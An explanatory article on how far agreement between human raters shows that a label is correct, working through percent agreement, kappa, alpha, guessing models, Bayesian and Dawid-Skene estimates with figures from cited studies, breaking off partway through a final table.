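# Agreement between human raters as evidence that a label is correct and an item is easy

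## What agreement between raters measures

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who label the same things separately give them the same labels. Researchers use it when they need labels but have no answer key. For example, a political scientist may want every speech in an archive sorted by topic, or a company that trains a machine-learning system may want thousands of comments marked as abusive or harmless. They usually give each item (one speech or one comment) to two or more raters, compare the answers, and keep the shared answer as the reference label, which later users of the data treat as correct.

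Relying on agreement assumes that people who work separately would seldom give the same answer unless something in the item led them to it. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) states the common form of this assumption, that data count as reliable when several raters agree on the labels to a degree that suits the purpose of the study. This involves two inferences, and either can fail without the other. One is that a single label can be trusted because the dataset's agreement rate is high, and the other is that labels are correct because they are consistent.

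A dataset's agreement rate may not show whether a particular label is correct. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a collection of English sentences in which trained students marked the dictionary sense of a chosen word, with about 1,000 sentences for each of 116 words. Two to four students labelled 100 of the sentences for each word, and a single student labelled each of the other 900. Even high agreement on the 100 cannot show which of the 900 single labels are wrong, and it indicates the average quality of the 900 only if the 100 are a fair sample.

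When several raters label every item, the dataset's agreement rate is an average over items that differ a lot in how much the raters agree on them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts themselves for each of 14 yes-or-no tasks from published political science studies. With three raters there are three pairs to compare, so agreement on a text is 100% if all three give the same answer and one third if they split two to one. On the task of spotting texts about commercial issues, the average pair agreed 90% of the time, which means 85 texts were unanimous and 15 were split.

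Filtering items by agreement also changes the agreement rate. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Ullmann kept only the sentences on which most crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) agreed, then computed agreement statistics, so those statistics describe only the retained sentences. A builder who keeps only unanimous items will get 100% agreement, whatever the quality of the labels.

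*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) distinguishes stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Labels are stable if the same rater would give them again on another day. They are reproducible if other raters, working independently from the same instructions, would give them too. They are accurate if they match a known standard, which the builder of a new dataset lacks. Agreement between raters is evidence of reproducibility only if the raters work independently, share one set of instructions, label something close to a random sample of the items, and are ordinary enough that a similar group could be found elsewhere. Inferring that the labels are correct also requires assuming that the raters do not make the same mistakes.

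### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters gave the same label. With more than two raters, researchers average it over all pairs of raters. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example small enough to work through the main measures by hand, in which two raters, Meg and Owen, judged ten items as 0 or 1. The table counts the items for each combination of their answers.

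| | Owen: 0 | Owen: 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meg: 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg: 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

The two raters match on the five items that both called 0 and the one that both called 1, so percent agreement is 60%. But two people who assigned 0s and 1s without looking at the items would also match on some of them, and the more often both used 0, the more often they would match.

Cohen's kappa removes that part. With A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance,

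kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The chance term, C, depends on how often each rater uses each label. Meg gave 20% of the items a 1, and Owen gave 40% a 1. If their choices were independent, both would say 1 on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of items and both would say 0 on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so C is 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Meg and Owen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09, so they agree only slightly more than chance would predict.

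Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Meg and Owen disagree on 4 items of 10, so observed disagreement is 0.40. To calculate expected disagreement, alpha pools all 20 labels regardless of who gave them. The pool has 14 0s and 6 1s, so the probability that two labels drawn from it differ is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or 0.095. The same formula works for any number of raters, for items that some raters skipped, and for ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Cohen's kappa is limited to two raters and unordered labels.

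Alpha and kappa are close here but not equal. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, mistakenly calls them mathematically equivalent for two raters with no missing labels. The difference can matter. Suppose that on a very large set of items one rater says yes 80% of the time and the other 40%, and that they agree on half the items. Kappa's chance term is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so kappa is 0.11. Alpha uses the pooled labels, of which 60% are yes, so its chance term is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and alpha is −0.04. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this, because one rater's greater readiness to say yes is itself a disagreement, yet it lowers kappa's chance term and so raises kappa.

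### Accurate raters with low scores, wrong raters with perfect ones

Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels. To see that it is not necessary, suppose two independent raters are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task where 95% of the items have the same true label. They are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Each uses the common label on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of items, so chance agreement is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, and kappa is about 0.25. Yet of every 82 items on which they agree, 81 have the right label. Passonneau and Carpenter report a kappa below zero for this example because they compute chance agreement from the true label frequencies, 95% and 5%, instead of the frequencies of the raters' labels, and use the raters' accuracy in place of their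 observed agreement.

Nothing about the raters has to change for kappa to move. Here are the same two people on four datasets:

| Share of items with the commoner label | Percent agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 82% | 62% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

On the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, the agreement in the top row is "substantial" and the agreement in the bottom row is "slight". James notes that many fields still follow such scales, though no thresholds are universally accepted. Some measures are less sensitive to rare labels. One of them, Gwet's AC1, is about 0.76 for these raters on the 95% dataset, where kappa is 0.25.

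A low kappa on lopsided data partly reflects real errors on the rare label. In the 95% example, both raters give the rare label to 5% of all items, and in about a fifth of those cases both are wrong. Overall agreement is still high because most items get the common label. The tasks that Nakamura and colleagues labelled show the same pattern in real data. Average pairwise agreement was 88% on fiscal policy and slightly higher, at 90%, on commercial issues, but alpha was 0.734 for fiscal policy and only 0.372 for commercial issues. These figures imply that chance would have produced disagreement on about 45% of pairs in the fiscal task and about 16% in the commercial one. The raters' 12% disagreement on fiscal policy was about a quarter of the chance rate, while their 10% on commercial issues was well over half of it. An expected disagreement of 16% also implies that only about 9% of the commercial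 labels were yes. All three raters must therefore have marked no on nearly all of the 85 unanimous texts, so the 90% agreement is very little evidence of whether they could agree on what does count as a commercial issue.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute their low alphas partly to rare labels and partly to having done no joint training before they started. They also warn that with 100 texts and a rare label, one changed answer can shift alpha a lot. Small samples leave alpha uncertain in other tasks too. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five raters judge 40 newspaper articles and alpha is 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81, which includes values above and below a threshold of 0.8.

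High agreement is not sufficient for correct labels either, because the formulas do not use the true labels. Two raters who always give the wrong answer on a yes-or-no task match on every item, and their kappa and alpha are both 1 as long as both answers occur in the data. More generally, all three measures would stay the same if both raters swapped every yes for a no and every no for a yes. If raters err independently, a pair who are each right 90% of the time get the same scores as a pair who are each wrong 90% of the time.

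The practical worry is that raters will make the same mistakes on part of the data. Suppose 1,000 comments include 200 insults, and two raters both mark the 140 plain insults but miss the 60 sarcastic ones. They agree on all 1,000 comments and kappa is 1, but their labels miss 30% of the insults. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of raters who were always wrong in the datasets they had collected, but they report a milder case of shared error from a corpus one of them had helped to build. The task was to mark names in text, and several raters tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, so they agreed in error more often than independent mistakes would explain. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with data for educational software, points out more generally that a team can be perfectly reliable while sharing a misconception.

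Judging whether agreed labels are correct requires some information from outside the ratings. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, describe a common practice of checking whether the raters agree, then reviewing a sample of the agreed labels to see whether they are what the project wanted. The alternative is a statistical model of the raters' errors. The Dawid-Skene model, for example, estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes, but it has to assume that not too many raters are systematically wrong.

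### Easy, hard, ambiguous and misleading items

Whether agreement on an item is good evidence depends on the kind of item, and it helps to distinguish four. An easy item has a right answer that nearly every rater finds. A hard item has a right answer that many raters miss for different reasons, so their wrong answers vary. An ambiguous item has more than one defensible label under the instructions, and careful raters choose different ones. A misleading item has a right answer, but most raters choose the same wrong one, as they did with the sarcastic insults.

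An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how these items look to someone who sees only the votes. Five raters independently choose between two labels.

| Kind of item | How a single rater votes | Unanimous items per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | right 95% of the time | 774, practically all right |
| Hard | right 60% of the time | 88, of which 78 right and 10 wrong |
| Ambiguous | 50% for each defensible label | about 63, half for each label |
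| Misleading | right 15% of the time | 444, practically all wrong |

Hard and ambiguous items both produce split votes, and in a yes-or-no task the splits look much the same. Collecting more labels per item helps a little, since more votes make it easier to tell a 60–40 split from an even one, but an ambiguous item need not split evenly. Information about the raters helps more. Braylan and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of item by the effect of rater skill, which greatly reduces errors on some difficult items but makes no difference on ambiguous ones.

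Ambiguity also comes partly from the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and relabelled the same texts. Alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come because they wrote the new rules and had seen the texts before, but a rise that large suggests that many of the original disagreements came from the rules rather than carelessness.

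Raters tend to agree unanimously on both easy and misleading items, and adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help tell the two apart. If each rater has a 15% chance of being right on a misleading item, the majority of five raters is wrong about 97% of the time, and the majority of a hundred is almost always wrong. A rater who does not share the mistake can help distinguish misleading items from easy ones, as can checking the answer against something other than votes.

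## How many raters are needed, and how many agreements are accidents

Raters sometimes agree on an item only because they guessed and happened to guess alike. How often this happens depends on how many raters have to agree, how often they guess, and whether they work separately. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that builders usually hire one to five raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace the habit of collecting three to five labels per item to a 2008 machine learning paper that did not deal with evaluation.

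### Collecting the labels

Raters have to work independently, so they can't discuss an item until everyone has recorded a label. Showing them a suggested label can undo this independence even if they never meet, because they all see the same suggestion. This problem has become common because many teams now ask people to check labels proposed by a language model (a program such as GPT-4 that generates text).

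Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community services, and marked which of 20 themes were present. One group saw no suggestions, and the others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of tags, a list described as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the screen. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also marked.

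| Raters who had to give the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted answers. Someone who saw only the final labels would see an almost fivefold rise in unanimous support for GPT-4's choices, though the excerpts and instructions were the same. GPT-4 also appeared much better at the task. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list.

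The suggestions did not save time. Raters took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The themes were open to interpretation and the raters were not specialists, so experts on a factual task might resist suggestions better. It is unknown whether the assisted labels were worse, because there was no correct set of labels to compare them with.

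*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller check with a different result. Two raters reviewed a model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 pieces of text, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for another 160 texts. Two raters and 40 texts are too few to rule out a larger effect. A builder who wants to save time could still have raters label a random part of the data without suggestions, and report agreement only for that part.

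Raters should also be able to say that they are unsure. Two people who have to answer yes or no on 200 items they can't decide will match on about 100 by luck. If each of them chose "unsure" half the time instead, and the builder dropped every item with an unsure vote, about 50 items would remain and they would match on about 25. However, cautious raters will also skip some items they would have got right.

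Dataset builders should keep every rater's own label, with a rater ID that stays the same across items. A file with only majority labels can't show which items were unanimous, how often each rater used each label, or whether a rater was answering without reading.

### A model of guessing

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) show how to estimate the number of accidental agreements from the number of disagreements. They divide items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater independently flips a coin. Hard items include ambiguous ones, since the calculation does not depend on whether a right answer exists. The coin flip only roughly describes what people do, but it has some support from the researchers' earlier work on metaphor, in which raters who reviewed their own labels after four to eight weeks withdrew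 some of them.

The calculation starts with p, the probability that all raters agree on a hard item. If each rater chooses between yes and no by flipping a fair coin, two raters both say yes with probability 0.25 and both say no with probability 0.25, so p is 0.5. For three raters, p is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, and for five it is 0.03125 + 0.03125 = 0.0625.

Under this model, every item on which raters disagree must be hard. If there are d disagreements, and a hard item produces one with probability 1 − p, then

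expected accidental agreements = d × p / (1 − p).

With two raters, that means one accidental agreement for every disagreement. With three raters, there is one for every three disagreements, and with five, one for every fifteen.

Take 1,000 items that two raters have labelled, with 900 agreements and both labels equally common. Kappa is 0.8, which many researchers would accept as a sign of good data. The 100 disagreements imply about 100 accidental agreements, or 11% of the agreed items. There could be more, because the coins may have matched unusually often. If there are h hard items, the probability of exactly d disagreements is

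C(h, d) × (1 − p)^d × p^(h − d),

where C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from h. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman treat every value of h as equally likely beforehand and use this formula to find how probable each value is once d is known. They conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 125 of the agreements are accidents, which is 13.8% of the agreed items. They call this percentage the noise of the agreed subset.

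The same calculation gives noise of up to 15% for a real 1998 experiment in which two raters classified 992 phrases and disagreed on 121. To get the noise in a 1,000-item dataset down to 5%, two raters could disagree on at most 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

Raters who agree by accident can still be correct. If a hard yes-or-no item has a right answer and two raters guess at random, their matching guesses will be right about half the time. The 100 accidental agreements expected in the first example would therefore include about 50 wrong labels.

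Now suppose that five people label 1,000 items and are unanimous on 660. Kappa depends on how the votes split on the other 340, but if they split as coin flips most likely would, it is about 0.64, just below the customary minimum of 0.67 when Beigman Klebanov and Beigman wrote. Five coin flips all match only 1 time in 16, so the 340 disagreements imply only about 23 accidental agreements, and the noise among the unanimous items is at most 5% with 95% confidence. A builder who followed the custom would throw this dataset away and keep the one with a kappa of 0.8, even though the five raters' unanimous items are much cleaner. These items also cost more, because the process took 5,000 labels instead of 2,000 and yielded 240 fewer items.

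The model also gives kappa a simple interpretation. Suppose a share E of the items is easy, and two raters match on a hard item with probability q. Their overall agreement is then E + (1 − E)q. If the labels are distributed in the same way on easy and hard items, the agreement expected by chance is q, and

kappa = (E + (1 − E)q − q) / (1 − q) = E.

So a kappa of 0.8 means that about 80% of the items are easy. This estimate works well when the labels are about equally common and less well when one of them is rare. Kappa doesn't measure how good an agreed subset is, because it estimates the share of easy items in the whole dataset, while the noise in the subset depends on how many hard items the raters happened to agree on.

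Adding a third rater exposes more accidental agreements. If 800 of the 1,000 items are easy, two raters will agree by accident on about 100 of the 200 hard ones and three raters on about 50, which lowers the 95% limit on noise from 13.8% to 7.7%. This works only if the builder keeps only the unanimous items. Many projects instead use the third rater to break ties. On a yes-or-no task, every item then gets a majority label, so all 200 hard items stay in the dataset, twice as many as if the builder had used two raters and dropped the items they disagreed on.

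### Testing the model on 800 items

In *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010) looked for coin-flip items in real data, using 800 items from a benchmark for textual entailment, in which raters read a short text and decide whether a second statement follows from it. They collected 20 labels for each item from a pool of 441 crowdworkers and paid one cent for every two items labeled, or $80 in total.

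They then divided each item's labels at random into two sets of ten and counted the yes votes in one set. If every item were either a clear yes or a clear no, with some random mistakes, the counts should form two humps. The best version with two kinds of item fitted badly. A version with three kinds fitted well:

| Kind of item | Number of items | How often a rater says yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear no | 343 | 20% |
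| Close to a coin flip | 159 | 55% |
| Clear yes | 298 | 89% |

About 20% of the items are coin-flip items. Other versions that still fit acceptably have fewer, but never less than about 110, or 14%. The two researchers also tried to explain the votes with two kinds of item and raters of unequal ability, but that fitted much worse.

The numbers in the table also fitted the second set of ten labels, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the same crowdworkers labelled the same 800 items. The labels originally came in two batches, and the researchers mixed them because a three-kind model that fitted one batch failed on the other. Which items look like coin flips therefore depends partly on who labels them.

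The people who built the benchmark had already filtered these items, removing about 400 others because two experts disagreed on them or one of the organizers judged them unsuitable. One item that crowdworkers still found difficult pairs a text in which Sirhan shot Kennedy with the statement that Sirhan killed him. The experts had marked the statement as following from the text. They may have been better at the task, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also suggest that two or three computational linguists may be too similar to one another to represent how people normally read.

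They add a rough check on the experts. If experts, too, guessed with 50/50 odds on 110 of the 800 items, a new expert would match the benchmark's labels about 93% of the time. Groups of experts who relabelled parts of the benchmark matched 91% to 96% of the time. These figures are consistent with guessing, but occasional slips on easy items could also produce them.

### Inattentive raters

Snow and colleagues had already collected ten crowd labels for each of the same 800 items, from 164 people. The three-kind model did not fit these labels until Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assumed that some raters ignored the item and said yes 74% of the time, and even then it fit only narrowly. They estimated that these raters supplied about a fifth of the labels. An unpublished 2008 analysis by Carpenter, using a different method, also found quite a few raters guessing at random in that collection. Beigman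 Klebanov and Beigman did not need to assume any inattentive raters in their own data, possibly because they had paid more and hired only people with good records on the site, but they could not rule out other differences.

With ten raters per item, the inattentive ones did little harm. The majority label matched the experts' label on 89.7% of items in the earlier collection, against 92.5% and 90.8% in the two halves of the later one. Inattentive raters do more harm on small panels. Attentive raters say yes about 20% of the time when the answer is clearly no. If a fifth of labels come from people who say yes 74% of the time regardless of the item, the average rate of wrong yeses rises to about 31%. The probability that three raters all wrongly say yes then rises from 0.8% to 3%.

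Builders try to find such raters with check questions. Schroeder and colleagues put two in each person's set of about 20 excerpts, using cases on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed. The failure rate was 11.6%, though some of those failures may have been honest mistakes.

### The calculation for UrduMMLU

*URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes 26,389 multiple-choice questions for testing how well language models know Urdu and the subjects taught in it. About half come from websites that publish the answers. The rest come from Pakistani exam papers without answer keys, so the team used answers that two raters agreed on.

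The team gave 17,565 exam questions to pairs of raters drawn from a pool of 17. It dropped 1,247 questions because a rater flagged a fault, such as a missing diagram or two correct options, 243 because a rater was unsure, and five because only one rater had answered. The two raters chose the same option on 14,459 of the remaining 16,070 questions and different options on the other 1,611.

Each question has four options. If raters guess evenly among them on hard questions, they match a quarter of the time, so there is one accidental agreement for every three disagreements. With 1,611 disagreements, that gives 537 accidental agreements, or 3.7% of the agreed questions. But people who don't know an answer can often rule out some options. If both raters narrow a hard question down to the same two options and then guess, they match half the time, which gives 1,611 accidental agreements, or 11%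 of the agreed questions.

The 95% limits are about 4.0% and 11.8%. With this many questions, luck matters much less than how the raters guess, which the counts of agreements and disagreements do not show. Tabassum and colleagues report a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.866, which assumes that raters guess among all four options. If that figure is read as the share of easy questions, about 13,922 of the 16,070 questions are easy. This is 537 fewer than the number of agreements, which gives the lower estimate again.

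With four options, a quarter of the accidental agreements should be on the right answer, which leaves about 403 wrong answers, or 2.8% of the agreed questions. With two options, one of them correct, about 806 would be wrong, or 5.6%.

Both estimates may overstate pure guessing, because the instructions discouraged it. Raters were to skip a question if two options still seemed equally plausible after checking, or if about a minute of searching had not settled it. But the instructions also encouraged them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, with a target of 15 to 30 seconds per question. Two raters who find the same mistaken page will choose the same wrong answer, and the model would count that question as easy.

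### More items or more raters

Most projects can afford a fixed number of labels, so each extra rater per item means fewer items. Suppose a project can pay for 3,000 labels on a yes-or-no task in which 80% of items are easy and raters guess yes or no with equal probability on the rest.

| Raters per item | Items labelled | Unanimous items | Hard items among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
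| 2 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 11% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 850 | 6% |
| 5 | 600 | about 488 | 1.5% |

Going from two raters to five reduces the number of unanimous items by nearly two thirds and removes most of the accidental agreements. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for, since leftover noise matters more when they are used to detect small differences between models.

Recent studies have asked how to divide a budget to find out which of two AI models is better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated this comparison using human labels based on real datasets. They made one simulated model answer just as people do and added noise to make the other slightly worse. They then looked for the fewest total labels with which a statistical test would detect the difference. The table gives that total at one noise level, with the number of raters per item that worked best.

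| Dataset | Scoring against the majority label | Scoring against the full spread of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
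| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

Korn and Welty sum up the work by saying that three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten may be needed. This applies to capturing the range of opinion. For matching the majority label, using one or two raters on as many items as possible worked best in four of the five datasets.

The large numbers of raters should not be taken literally. With 240 raters per item, 250 labels cover only one tweet, which is too little to choose between two models. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because every simulated item comes from the same statistical distribution. Pandita, Korn and colleagues had not checked their results against newly collected data, which they say their lab could not afford.

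The simulation also treats every label as if it came from a new person. In practice one person labels many items, and someone who is strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels while keeping track of who gave them. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the researchers resampled whole batches with their raters, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave each label therefore makes a dataset look more informative than it is, and a builder who has discarded the raters' identifiers can't correct for this.

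*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each extra label helps predict the labels other raters give the same item. In three datasets of emotion labels, the second extra label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budgets tested, though one difference was not statistically significant. The paper presents this as a result about those datasets, not a general rule.

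### What the guessing model assumes away

The 2009 model assumes that raters never disagree on an easy item, but in the 2010 data crowdworkers got clear items wrong 10% to 20% of the time. Suppose two such raters had labelled the 800 entailment items. From the numbers in the three-kind table, they would agree on about 556 and disagree on 244. The model would count all 244 disagreements as hard items, which would imply about 244 accidental agreements, or 44% of the agreed items. But about 165 of those disagreements would be mistakes on clear items, and only about 80 of the agreements, or 14%, would be accidental. The model can therefore overestimate the noise about threefold when raters are careless. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that the model would need to allow for random errors on easy items if there were many raters, and that there may be several degrees of hardness.

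Lopsided guessing has the opposite effect. People who are unsure whether a comment is abusive may say no most of the time. If two raters each say no to 90% of hard items, they match on 82% of them and disagree on 18%, so 100 disagreements would imply about 456 accidental agreements instead of the 100 implied by even guessing. The model allows for an unfair coin, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate its bias from the items on which raters disagreed. With two raters and two labels, each of those items has one yes and one no, so the estimate of p can never be higher than 0.5, however strongly both raters lean towards no. With three raters, the estimate would reflect part of the lean, because most splits would be two no votes and one yes. This limitation matters most when one label is rare, as in the commercial-issues task that Nakamura and colleagues labelled.

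The model also leaves out errors that raters share, because it counts misleading items as easy. UrduMMLU's 1,611 disagreements would give the same noise estimate even if its raters had all learned the same mistake from a textbook.

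## Calculating the probability that an agreed label is right

A builder who knows how accurate the raters are can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an agreed label is right. Suppose half of a large set of comments are abusive, and three raters judge every comment independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of comments, and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. So when they agree, the label is right with probability 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%.

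For raters who are each right 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.091), or only 65%. Three such raters agree on about a quarter of the comments, so a builder who kept those comments would have a dataset of reasonable size, but more than a third of its labels would be wrong.

The effect of each vote is easier to see in odds. If a rater's accuracy is a, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of its label by a / (1 − a), which is 4 for an 80% rater and 1.22 for a 55% rater. Three unanimous 80% raters therefore give odds of 64 to 1. It takes 21 unanimous 55% raters to reach those odds, and they would agree on only about four comments in a million. Among equally accurate raters, opposing votes cancel, so a 4–1 vote gives the same odds as a 3–0 vote, and a 2–1 vote gives the same odds as one rater's label.

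The probability also depends on how common each label is. If 5% of comments are abusive, the odds that a comment is abusive are 1 to 19 before anyone rates it. Three votes of "abusive" from raters who are each right 80% of the time raise the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. Three votes of "harmless" from the same raters would make that label 99.9% likely to be right.

Agreement is stronger evidence that a label is right when there are more answer options, provided the raters' mistakes are spread across them. Suppose three raters answer four-option questions, are each right 55% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When all three agree, they are right 94% of the time. If all their mistakes fall on the same wrong option, the figure drops to 65%, the same as with two options.

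### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All these calculations assume conditional independence: among items with the same true label, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under this assumption, a builder can work out the raters' accuracy from how often they agree. If two raters have the same accuracy a and both labels are equally common, their agreement rate is A = a² + (1 − a)², so

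a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 82% implies that each rater is right 90% of the time, as long as raters are right more often than wrong. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to more than two labels. The method assumes that all raters have the same error rates, mistake one label for another equally often in both directions, and are right more than half the time on every label. It also requires knowing how common each label is.

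The estimate is poor for raters whose accuracy is close to chance. Two raters who are each right 55% of the time agree on 50.5% of items, and two people flipping coins agree on 50%. That difference is far too small to detect with 1,000 items.

With three raters, we can calculate each rater's accuracy without assuming that all three are equally accurate. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. If the two labels are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both labels, then for each pair 2A − 1 equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where A is the pair's agreement rate and a₁ and a₂ are the two raters' accuracies. The values of 2A − 1 for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ann's factor, 2a − 1, is therefore √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. Ann's accuracy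 is the highest because Ben and Cal each agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true answers. Their model has three sets of unknowns: the true label of each item, the frequency of each label, and a table of error rates for each rater. For each possible true label, such as "abusive" or "harmless", the table gives the probability that the rater will choose each label.

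The true labels, the tables and the frequencies are all unknown, so the method starts from a guess at the labels, often the majority labels. It then alternates between estimating the tables and frequencies by counting, as if the current labels were correct, and using Bayes' rule to recalculate the labels from those estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both steps.

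In the label step, the method multiplies the frequency of each possible true label by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did on the item if that label were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The error-rate step uses these probabilities as fractional counts. A comment with a 0.7 probability of being abusive counts as 0.7 of an abusive comment and 0.3 of a harmless one. If the comments Ann labelled add up to 50 abusive ones, and those she called harmless account for 10 of the 50, then she misses 20% of abusive comments. The new frequency of each label is its average probability over all items.

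The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though Bucarelli and colleagues warn that the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on their starting values. Every solution also has a mirror image, in which the labels are swapped and good raters become bad ones. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the votes can't rule this out, so the builder has to make an assumption, for instance that a particular rater is better than chance.

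### When the majority is probably wrong

Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate the label step with a two-category example. Category 1 makes up 20% of items, and two of the three raters choose it.

| | Chooses 1 when 1 is true | Chooses 1 when 2 is true | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Rater B | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Rater C | 90% | 20% | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that category 1 is correct is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, even though most of the raters chose it.

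Rater A's vote favours category 1 by 75 to 40, and rater B's by 65 to 30. Together, the two votes multiply the odds of category 1 by about 4, which only cancels the 4-to-1 advantage category 2 has from being more common. Rater C seldom misses category 1, so C's vote for category 2 favours that category by 8 to 1.

The same tables show that the probability that a unanimous vote is right depends on the category. It would be 82% if all three raters had chosen category 1, and 99.4% if all three had chosen category 2.

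With an error table, even raters with low accuracy can provide useful evidence. When abuse is rare, someone who flags every abusive comment and half the harmless ones is right only about half the time, but a comment they call harmless is certainly harmless. A rater who says "abusive" 90% of the time regardless of the comment has the same probabilities in both rows, so their votes don't change the probability that a comment is abusive.

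### Confident labels for words with low agreement

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to 45 of the 116 words in the corpus that students had labelled with dictionary senses. They took up to about 1,000 sentences for each word and collected 20 to 25 labels per sentence from a total of 228 crowdworkers, who received no training but had long records of approved work. Each final label cost about $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels, and only one student had labelled most of the sentences in the students' data.

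The students had often agreed poorly on these words. Alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of them according to the text of the paper, or 23 by its table. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of its labels a probability above 0.99. The results for four of the words were:

| Word | Students' alpha | Students' pairwise agreement | Sentences with a label at 0.99 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
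| add (verb) | 0.55 | 72% | 94% |
| date (noun) | 0.47 | 57% | 97% |
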